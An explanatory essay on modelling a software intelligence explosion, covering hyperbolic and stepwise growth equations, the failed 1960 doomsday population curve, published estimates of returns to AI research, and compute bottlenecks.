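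Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while Li and colleagues use it for λ/β. Both quantities exceed 1 under the same conditions, so a reader who confuses them will still be right about whether the model has a singularity, but can be badly wrong about when it occurs. If p is Ord's exponent and r is λ/β, then p = 1 + β(r − 1), so an estimate of r alone doesn't give a date. For example, if r is 1.25, β is 0.8 and software starts with a 4.5-month doubling time, then p is 1.2 and the software reaches infinity after 2.7 years. If β is 0.2 instead, p is only 1.05 and it takes almost 11 years.

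Most of the model's assumptions are in the step L = CA. This step leaves out human researchers, treats doubling efficiency as equivalent to doubling the workforce, and makes labour the only input, which ignores time spent waiting for experiments. A also cannot be a test score, because doubling a model's score does not double the labour it supplies, and the formula for p would then be wrong.

### Early models of the loop

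Computer scientists modelled a similar feedback loop, with faster chips in place of better software, long before economists did. In Moravec (1999), *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, each unit of "world knowledge" multiplies computer speed, V, by the same factor. A constant number of people add knowledge at a constant rate, so speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, which gives dV/dt = V², the basic equation with p = 2.

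A later version, which Sandberg describes, adds the computers' research to the people's, so that dV/dt = V + V², where V is computer speed and V = 1 is the speed at which computers contribute as much as people. The first term dominates while computers are slow, and the second once they are fast. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the singularity, the growth rate in this model is less than 1% higher than it would be with people alone. Three years before, it is about 55% higher. An analyst with decades of excellent data on Moore's Law would have found almost no sign of the second term, although that term produces the singularity.

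Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added a budget. Others have since drawn a simpler example of halving times from his model. He assumed that the computing a dollar buys doubles every four years while human computer scientists do the work, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the combined size of the human and artificial research community. Each year the community spends money on computers that serve as additional researchers. If the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the original community's capacity at starting prices, the model reaches infinity in about 11 years. With ten times the money, it takes less than five years, and with a tenth of the money, more than 21. A hundredfold difference in spending changes the wait by less than a factor of five because most of the growth comes from the feedback between computing and research, not from the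 budget.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, writing that infinities in science usually indicate "a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought the equations were most likely to fail in assuming that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he admitted he had only "faith" in those not yet discovered. He instead forecast that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

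Kurzweil's model stays finite because it omits any effect of knowledge on the supply of computing. Knowledge grows with the supply of computing, but that supply follows a fixed exponential curve. Sandberg could see no reason for this, since a more knowledgeable society would presumably build more computers. He found that with any feedback of that kind, the model behaves like Moravec's and has a singularity.

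### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

When dA/dt is proportional to a power of A, super-exponential growth always leads to a singularity, so Ord starts instead from dA/dt = f(A), where f can be almost any function. Progress at level A has speed f(A), so a small gain dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times over every level from the start to infinity gives the time A takes to become infinite. If this total is finite, there is a singularity at that time; otherwise, A keeps growing forever but is finite on every date.

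The simplest function for dA/dt that makes growth super-exponential without a singularity is A log A. With natural logarithms and a starting value of about 2.7, A reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,618 after two, about 500 million after three and about 5 × 10²³ after four. This is double exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially.

A model without a singularity can still produce dangerous growth sooner than a model with one. If f(A) is A^1.1 and A starts from the same level, the model reaches infinity shortly after t = 9. But at t = 4 its level is only about 930, and it stays far behind the A log A model until the last twentieth of a time unit before it reaches infinity. The A log A model never reaches infinity, but it reaches a billionfold increase much earlier, so it is the more worrying model for anyone concerned about growth of that size.

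Ord gives an example of how A log A could arise. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another's work. Kurzweil had made a similar argument in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. He reasoned that when the internet doubles in size, it serves twice as many people but is only slightly more valuable to each of them.

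In a model without delays, growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite occurs only in a very narrow range of cases. Raising the logarithm to the power 1.01 is enough to bring the singularity back. Sandberg shows that Moravec had already found nearly the same boundary. A speed of A(1 + log A) gives a double exponential, while squaring the logarithm makes A infinite at t = π/2.

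This limits what measurements can prove. Researchers could correctly measure p = 1.4 while AI efficiency rises tenfold, but there would be no singularity if returns then fell so that growth was only exponential once efficiency had risen a thousandfold. Returns could also start below 1 and rise later. Whether the total time is finite depends on f at every level, including levels that nobody has observed. Ord therefore treats a measured value above 1 as limited evidence for a singularity and a value below 1 as limited evidence against one. He also recommends checking whether the value is rising or falling.

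### When improvements come in steps

In the equations so far, each tiny improvement speeds up research at once. In practice, AI developers have to train and deploy a new model before it can help them build the next. Ord represents this delay by letting A jump once per development cycle, so the next level is A + f(A).

With p = 2, a starting level of 1 and steps one unit of time long, the stepwise model gives levels of 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The continuous model with the same p reaches infinity at time 1, when the stepwise model is at 2. For any choice of f, the stepwise model's level is finite on every date, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps of fixed length fit in before that date.

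Step length still matters a great deal. The middle row of the table has ten steps per unit of time, each adding a tenth of A².

| Time | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 1 | 2 | 10 | infinite | – | – |
| Ten steps per unit | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 16,250 | more than 10¹⁰⁰ |
| One step per unit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Up to about time 1, the middle row follows the continuous model but grows slightly more slowly. By time 2 its level is finite but far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is as much a sign of a broken model as an infinite level would be.

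Li and colleagues reach a similar result while keeping time continuous. In their model, research labour depends on how good the software was some fixed time ago, and they prove that any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had improved by a factor of 10,000 would reach a factor of 100 million 6.4 months later. The proof assumes that improvements affect research only after the delay, so the result would not apply if some, such as a better way of prompting existing models, also helped immediately.

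A singularity is possible again if the generations get shorter. Ord proves that it then occurs exactly when both the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time and the total gain grows without limit.

If the first generation takes a year and the following ones take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains are. Progress could still be very large, since about 12,000 generations would fit into ten years. If the later generations instead take a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth of a year and so on, all the generations fit into about 20 months, and a gain of one unit per generation is enough for a singularity. Moravec found the same contrast in his model, where a singularity occurs if machine speed rises with the square of the generation number, but not if it rises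 only in proportion to that number.

The halving example from Solomonoff's work (two years, then one, then a half) passes both tests, since its generation times add up to only four years and the speed doubles without limit. It is therefore more robust than the p = 2 equation, which loses its singularity if the steps have a fixed length. But it assumes that engineers, human or artificial, can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips within days, then hours, then seconds.

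A singularity can be too slow to matter. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, infinitely many generations take about 100 years in total.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time, which forecasters quote far more often. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the doubling time falls from one step to less than a fifth of a step, while the generation time stays at one step. A shrinking doubling time shows that growth is super-exponential, but growth can reach a singularity only if the generation time also shrinks. Companies rarely publish their generation times. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report them, especially for the first stage of training and for later reinforcement learning.

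### The curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast from a hyperbolic curve, the 1960 population model that Thorstad recalls, has just expired. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of the world's population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a milk bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of choking on its own numbers. Their fitted curve was

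population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (years left)^0.99

with infinity in late 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The estimates typically missed the curve by about 7%. The exact date, Friday 13 November, was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday. So, more or less, was the conclusion that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

According to the paper, Napoleon could have used the same method to predict the date to within 30 years. The curve also did well for decades after publication. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". For 2020, however, the formula gives about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number. The population was about 8.3 billion in mid-2026 and growing by 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

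Accounts differ on when the curve failed. Sandberg puts the break at about 1970, while IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) puts it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has population still ahead of the curve in 1994. The earliest and latest dates differ mainly because the growth rate began to fall long before the total dropped below the curve. On a hyperbola the growth rate must keep rising, and on this one it is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left. According to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026), the real rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year. The curve required only 1.6% at the time, so the population stayed ahead of it for another three decades while growth slowed. Checking the growth rate could therefore have revealed the problem a generation before the totals did. By 2020 the curve required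 growth of 14% a year, and the real rate was below 1%.

The cause was a broken link in the feedback loop. In economist Michael Kremer's model, as set out by Sandberg, more people have more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. If income per person stays at subsistence level, population growth is proportional to the square of the population, which is the basic equation with p = 2. But as families became richer, they had fewer children. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports a fall from more than five children per woman in the 1960s to 2.3. People went on having ideas and producing more food, but the extra food no longer led to more people. The corresponding link in the software model is L = CA, which assumes that AI companies will turn every gain in efficiency into more research.

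Biology would have kept the population from following the curve anyway. Each doubling on the curve takes about half the time left before the singularity, so from 2020 the population would have had to double in about three and a half years. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960* argues that even in the Garden of Eden a population could not do more than double each generation. The exact limit is debatable, since large families can exceed that rate, but a human generation takes much longer than three and a half years. In Ord's terms, human generation times do not shrink towards zero, so the singularity was impossible from the start.

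The margin of 5.5 years measured only how precisely the data fixed the date, assuming the curve had the right form. A wrong form was by far the larger risk. Even among hyperbolas, the data did not determine the date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) recounts a later attempt to fit population figures up to 2000 with singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050. All three fits were possible with small changes to the exponent.

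Yakovenko, a physicist, recommends plotting 1 divided by the population, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line falling to zero and departures from it are easy to see. The plot shows a straight line from about 1800 to 2000 that would reach zero in 2030. The slope is much shallower before 1700, and after 2000 the curve clearly bends away from zero. The hyperbolic law that von Foerster's team extended over two thousand years therefore fits only about three hundred of them.

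Replacing the failed curve with another is not much safer. Yakovenko's own formula replaces the singularity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The estimate for mid-2026 is already higher than that. He used World Bank figures, which run slightly below those of the United Nations, but this can explain only a small part of the excess. The United Nations (2024), whose demographers model births and deaths, expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

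### Floors, ceilings and S-curves

An intelligence explosion would also run into limits, and the type of limit determines the shape of the curve. Ord finds a minimum generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, particularly likely. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of its research ability, so the gains soon run out. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times without bringing any of them close to zero.

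Suppose AI efficiency doubles with each trip round the loop, the first trip takes a year, and every later trip is 10% shorter than the one before. If trips can keep getting shorter without limit, efficiency reaches infinity after exactly ten years. Now add a floor, so that no trip can take less than three months. The two models are identical for more than seven and a half years, by which time efficiency has risen about 16,000-fold. At ten years, efficiency in the model with the floor has risen about 8 million-fold and is growing sixteenfold a year. The floor removes the singularity, but growth is still far faster than any in economic history.

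Ord describes the whole course as four phases, which he numbers from 0:

- **Phase 0:** People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at the human pace.
- **Phase 1:** AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so growth is super-exponential.
- **Phase 2:** Generation times reach their floor, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
- **Phase 3:** AI approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a stop.

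Only phase 1 looks like the curves in singularity forecasts, and someone who fitted a hyperbola to it would wrongly predict that the curve reaches infinity at a finite time. The sequence also depends on each trip multiplying A by a constant factor. If each trip added a constant amount instead, phase 2 would be a straight line.

The final phase produces an S-curve, for which the standard equation is dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. While A is small relative to K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. If the ceiling is a thousand times the starting level, the growth rate falls by only 1% by the time A has risen tenfold, and by 10% by the time it has risen a hundredfold. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to detect a 1% slowdown, so we can infer very little about how far away the ceiling is from steady exponential growth so far. Ord applies a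 similar correction to super-exponential growth, which can follow a hyperbola closely and then level off.

Overall progress can continue after one technology reaches its ceiling. Sandberg cites a 1975 study by François Meyer and Jacques Vallée, who found that progress in several fields, such as power and speed, had been faster than exponential even though each technology followed an S-curve, because new technologies kept replacing old ones before progress ran out. This pattern lasts only as long as people, or machines, find the next technology in time. Even if they do, nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space within reach grows only with the cube of time, and growth that depends on matter and energy must eventually slow to that pace.

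Some economists have treated infinity as a reason to reject a model. Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen argued that knowledge can't become infinite on a finite date, which rules out any p above 1. They also argued that it can't have started from nothing on a finite date, which rules out any p below 1, so only exactly exponential growth is left. Sandberg objects that their argument requires a simplified model to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also gives infinities, when the distance between two masses falls to zero, and it still predicts the motions of the planets well. A growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, not by whether it reaches infinity.

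The model must fail by the date of its singularity, but it may fail much earlier, as the population curve did. Analysts can check for this by working out what the model requires before that date. In Li and colleagues' illustration, efficiency becomes infinite after nearly 17 months. The first doubling takes 3.9 months, the third takes 2.3 months and the tenth takes about ten days. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a leading model takes about three months. The third doubling is still possible, because one training run can more than double efficiency and developers can improve a model after training. The tenth would require a way of improving AI that rarely involves training a new model from scratch, and the equation does not include one.

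## Estimating whether research returns can sustain the feedback

In the simplest model of the software loop, progress accelerates if the returns to software research, r, are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. Analysts can estimate r before AI takes over research by comparing how fast software improved over past decades with how fast research effort grew. Most published estimates are close enough to 1 that their error ranges include values on both sides of it.

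### Dividing one growth rate by another

The usual method estimates r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of input. In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed for a given score halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022, while the number of researchers publishing in the field doubled roughly every 13 months, so r is about 1.45.

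For example, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that doubling AI labour doubles the pace of research (λ = 1), and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. After that, the same chips do twice as much research per month. If r is 1.2, the second doubling needs 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the first, so it takes 12 × 1.78 / 2 = 10.7 months. If r is 0.8, the second doubling needs 2.38 times as much research as the first and takes 14.3 months.

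| r | Months for each of the first five doublings | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24.0 | 7.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5, 7.6 | 4 years |

Growth fizzles out in the top row and heads for a mathematical singularity nine years away in the bottom row, but the rows are not dramatically different for the first few years. The starting speed can matter more than r. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example with r = 0.7 in which the first doubling takes only a month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but AI software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

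### A chess program on both sides of the threshold

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input estimates r well only if both have grown steadily for a long time. A team that never grows still makes some discoveries, so this method would give it an infinite r.

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r in two ways for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They converted its rating gains between 2013 and 2024 into savings in computing power, and used the number of tests per day on the project's shared testing platform as the research input. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 2.4. They then fitted Jones's equation to 255 measurements of the program's progress, allowing for random jumps such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to judge positions with a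 small neural network. This gave r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The same data imply a strong explosion by the first method and probably a fizzle by the second, although the second estimate is not precise enough to rule out values slightly above 1.

Chess had the best data. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress each. They started from a very broad range of possible values for r and narrowed it using that single observation, which is reasonable but leaves no data for checking whether the equation fits. In all four fields, the central estimate of λ was above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of research, and nobody believes that. The data may still determine r, the ratio λ/β, more precisely than either λ or β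 separately.

### What "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found

Sceptics often cite "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a 2020 article by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. It is the source of Thorstad's figure for the rising research effort behind Moore's Law. For the US economy as a whole, the article implies an r of about 0.32. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research input grew by 5.15%.

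When Erdil and colleagues tested the figures for the whole economy, they couldn't reject the possibility that research input had no effect on productivity. Research input and productivity rise so smoothly together (correlation 0.974) that 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations for separating the effect of more research from the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Assuming that research did drive productivity gives an r of about 0.25 with a fairly small error, but support for that assumption has to come from outside these data.

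The chip industry is a better guide to what the article means for AI. Ideas for better chips clearly got harder to find, yet Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Davidson that r has been about 7 historically for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. (They warn that both may be too high.) The estimates are high because chips improved much faster than research effort grew, despite the rising difficulty. Answering the question in the article's title therefore doesn't settle whether research returns can sustain an explosion, since ideas get harder to find at any finite value of r, including values well above 1.

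### Estimates for AI software

Eth and Davidson first estimated how fast efficiency was growing. One analysis found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved every 8 months, and another found that the cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months. The first leaves out improvements made after training and the second includes cheaper hardware, so they settled on 6 months. For r, they relied mainly on the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, especially the 1.4 for computer vision. They argued that improvements after training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might double it again. Their best guess was 1 to 4. Because hardware had been growing throughout, they lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stopped growing.

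The first number in that chain is estimated from data, and the later adjustments are judgements. They are sensible, and Eth and Davidson present them as judgements, but a reader who sees "r is 1 to 4" in a summary could easily mistake it for a measurement.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). This estimate is also based on computer vision.

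In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the method of Erdil and colleagues to language models. Using the number of published papers as the research input, they estimated r at 1.89. This is the only estimate for language models whose whole range lies above 1. They then measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, computing power about 3.7-fold and efficiency roughly threefold. Weighting computing power at two thirds of research input gives an r of about 0.96, half the estimate from counting papers.

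The most recent estimate is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Pooling four estimates, Tadepalli found that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at AI companies grew 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors is 1.07. Tadepalli's model has a further condition, about how quickly AI takes over new research tasks.

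| Source | Data | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted by judgement | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with hardware fixed |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program; tests per day | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision; authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning; authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
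| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision; papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | – |
| Tadepalli | Pooled efficiency estimates; staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

(The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate cover 95% of the probability, and the others from Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill cover 90%.)

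The rows above 1 are not all independent. Three come directly from computer vision, which also supplies the starting point for Eth and Davidson and one of the four estimates that Tadepalli pooled. An error in that field's efficiency figure is quite possible and would shift much of the table. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed level halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, rather than every 9. At that rate, if the number of researchers still doubled every 13 months, r would be about 0.8.

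### What counts as research effort

Headcount is a poor measure of research effort and can mislead in either direction. For example, language models use "residual connections", which pass information past some layers of a network and were invented by computer vision researchers. A count of language researchers or of OpenAI's staff leaves those inventors out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that such omissions make estimates of r too low. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies have, so including it would lower the measured growth of research input and raise the estimate. But they see no good way to include it, because most computer vision papers did not contribute to language models, and nobody knows how much computing power academics have used over time.

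New staff may also be less productive than existing staff. In that case, true effort grew more slowly than headcount, and r is again higher than it looks.

AI assistance has the opposite effect. If AI tools raised each researcher's output by 30% a year while staff grew 2.4-fold, research effort would have grown about threefold a year, and Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would fall to 0.82. Headcount is becoming a less useful measure of research effort as companies hand more work to AI, which is also when the estimate matters most.

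### Software progress that needed more computing power

All these estimates come from years when AI developers' computing power was growing rapidly, but a software intelligence explosion has to work without that growth. If better hardware let researchers find better algorithms, then r measures the returns to people and chips together.

Ho and Whitfill tried to correct for this. OpenAI's 2024 budget included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing was 59% of the two combined. When they counted only research staff, and included equity and a broader set of research costs, the share came to about 75%. They used the average, 67%. In a competitive market, an input's share of spending roughly matches its contribution to output, so labour contributes about a third. If AI multiplies the labour while the chips stay fixed, only that third of the effect remains.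 Dividing by three lowers 1.89 to 0.63 and 0.96 to 0.32, and all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates fall below 1.

This is the most serious objection to the optimistic estimates. But the size of the cut depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, and we can't tell from a budget share what would happen if labour became a thousand times as plentiful.

A second line of evidence comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of language model with and without particular improvements to see which algorithms mattered. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scales. Only a factor of 2.6, or about 9% a year, was independent of scale. Dividing that annual rate by the same growth in staff gives an r of about 0.1, while the other three efficiency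 estimates that Tadepalli used give values between 1.07 and 1.36.

An r of 0.1 is probably too pessimistic as a forecast. A company that stopped buying chips would still have an enormous number of them, so a new algorithm that works best at large scale would still deliver its full benefit. But the company would lose the extra benefit that old algorithms gained as its computing power grew, along with the easy discoveries available to whoever first reaches a new scale. Eth and Davidson concede that losing those discoveries might make returns diminish much more steeply.

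Their main reply is that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a training run needs a tenth of the computing power it used to, the same chips can do ten times as many runs. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But small experiments may be least useful for finding the most important algorithms. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at scale take the most computing power to find and validate.

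Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from historical data, and would rather run experiments. One proposal is to randomly assign computing budgets to research teams and compare how many useful algorithms they find. This would separate the effects of computing power and talent. Fitting curves to historical data can't do that, because companies gave their best researchers the most chips. Only a few companies could afford to test the results at the largest scales, however. One reader of the proposal doubted that the experiments would add much to existing machine learning research, and preferred to study what stops AI from doing research tasks now, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples.

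### Old fields and untested speeds

Some of the evidence comes from software that has little in common with modern language models. Erdil and colleagues' highest estimate of r, 3.5, is for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form, and their estimate for linear programming, which finds the best mix of quantities under a set of constraints, is 1.1. Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general, by dividing the median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They got 4 and recommended taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt". Improvement varied widely around the median, with close to half of the families of algorithms hardly improving and about a quarter doubling in efficiency in under a year.

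Language models are closer to the systems that would do the research, but their record is short, and the way developers improve them has changed. The data behind the 8-month figure end in 2023, before models that reason at length before answering. Ho and Whitfill assumed a constant rate of software progress because they had only an average, and they think progress may have sped up with reasoning models.

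Even a perfect estimate of research returns for 2026 would measure them at only one rate of growth in research labour. Jones wrote his equation for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and productivity rise by a few percent a year. In a software explosion, research labour might rise by several factors of ten in a few years. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so under it, suddenly adding a huge number of AI researchers would produce almost instant progress. Ho and Whitfill object that infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

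The value of r must also eventually reach zero, because there is a limit to what AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the first AI that can automate research, so r could stay above 1 for a long stretch of progress, but we can't determine how long from historical data.

### Naam's estimate that the loop is far too weak

In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Ramez Naam (2026) puts the strength of the self-improvement loop much lower, estimating that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving extremely fast by the standards of other technologies, but without a sudden leap to superintelligence any time soon.

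If "strength" works like r, with 1 as the threshold, Naam's figure corresponds to an r of between 0.1 and 0.2, which is below the low end of every estimate in the table. With λ = 1, the second doubling would take 16 times as long as the first if r = 0.2, and 512 times as long if r = 0.1, so the feedback would fade almost immediately.

An analyst could get an estimate this low by counting only the efficiency gains that don't depend on scale, which gives about 0.1. Including computing power in the research input and holding it fixed could also produce a low estimate, about 0.3 on Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI.

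The third choice is to measure the loop as it runs today, while people still do much of the work. Suppose AI supplies a fifth of all research effort. Doubling its efficiency then raises total effort by about 20% instead of 100%, so the feedback is only a fifth as strong, and a true r of 1.07 would be measured as 0.21. The loop would seem to need five times its present strength, but nearly all of the shortfall would disappear once AI did all the research. Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses the model from a paper by nine economists. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), describe the paper in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as a series of simple models of how AI may speed up AI research. Tadepalli, who derives the returns from a model of research tasks, notes that the paper's framework centres on observed responses instead. Observed responses need fewer assumptions,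 but they can change a great deal as AI takes over more of the work.

Some of Naam's supporting points are weaker than his headline number. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources and that ideas get harder to find. Both are true, but they were also true of the chip industry, where r was well above 1.

Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the field needs better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic because the case depends on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that the answer matters much in practice, since AI is improving so quickly anyway.

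On the published figures, it is quite plausible that r is somewhat below 1 if hardware is held fixed, and this may be the more likely outcome if experiments need as much computing power as OpenAI's budget suggests. An r of 0.1 or 0.2 is harder to defend, because it requires either that nearly all past software progress would have been impossible without growing hardware, or that today's partly automated loop is a good model of a fully automated one.

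### What an estimate of r should report

A statement such as "r is 1.2" is nearly useless unless the analyst says whether it refers to training or running AI systems more efficiently, since only the second directly increases the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can support. The analyst should also say how research input was measured, and preferably report the result under a second measure. When Ho and Whitfill used OpenAI's own inputs instead of papers, their estimate for language models fell by half, to below the threshold.

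Both growth rates should cover the same years. Tadepalli acknowledges that they don't match, since staff growth is measured mostly from late 2022 onwards and the main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025. If hiring slowed between the two periods, the ratio compares efficiency growth with staff growth from a time when hiring was faster.

Converting the estimate into a speed also requires a value for λ. With Stockfish's r of about 0.83, a doubling that took 12 months would be followed by one that took 13.9 months if λ were 1, but only 12.7 months with the λ of 0.39 that Erdil and colleagues found. The slowdown is smaller at the lower λ because weak returns to extra labour dampen a slowdown as well as an acceleration.

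Finally, the analyst should give the range, the probability that r is above 1, and the corresponding value if computing power stops growing. Tadepalli's efficiency estimate has a central value of 1.07, slightly above 1, but the simulations behind it put r above 1 in only 56% of cases. They also leave out any limit from the computing power that experiments need.

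## Allowing for bottlenecks and carrying the uncertainty through

Returns to research above 1 lead to acceleration only if research can use a rapidly growing supply of AI labour. People might still have to do some of the work, experiments need computing power, and AI can't learn a skill without examples or practice. Modelling these limits adds inputs, most of them poorly measured, so the analyst also has to work out how the errors combine.

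### When part of the work stays slow

Suppose AI does 90% of research work 100 times as fast, and the other 10% takes as long as before. A 100-day project then needs 10 days for the unchanged part and 0.9 days for the rest. The total is 10.9 days, so the project goes about nine times as fast.

The slow tenth now takes 92% of the time. If AI did its part ten times faster still, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9. If AI instead did 99% of the work at the original 100-fold speed, the speed-up would be 50. Analysts therefore need to measure the share of slow work much more carefully than the speed of the rest.

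This arithmetic holds only if every project needs its ten slow days, but researchers change their methods when one input becomes abundant. A laboratory where programming takes almost no effort might run a hundred simulations to avoid one slow experiment.

Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If computing power halves in price relative to labour and the company then uses four times as much per researcher, σ is 2. If the company keeps the same ratio at any price, σ is 0. Inputs are called substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

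If labour (L) and computing power (C) start out equally important, the standard formula is

research effort = (½C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of C × L. The table shows the factor by which research effort rises when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
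| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling no matter how much labour the company adds. The ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 512 when σ is 0.9. A σ slightly below 1 therefore still allows a very large acceleration, though not an endless one.

### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how σ affects the software loop once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research effort, which is why Ho and Whitfill divided their estimates by three. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves.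 But if ideas did get easier to find in this way, a fixed team of people could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

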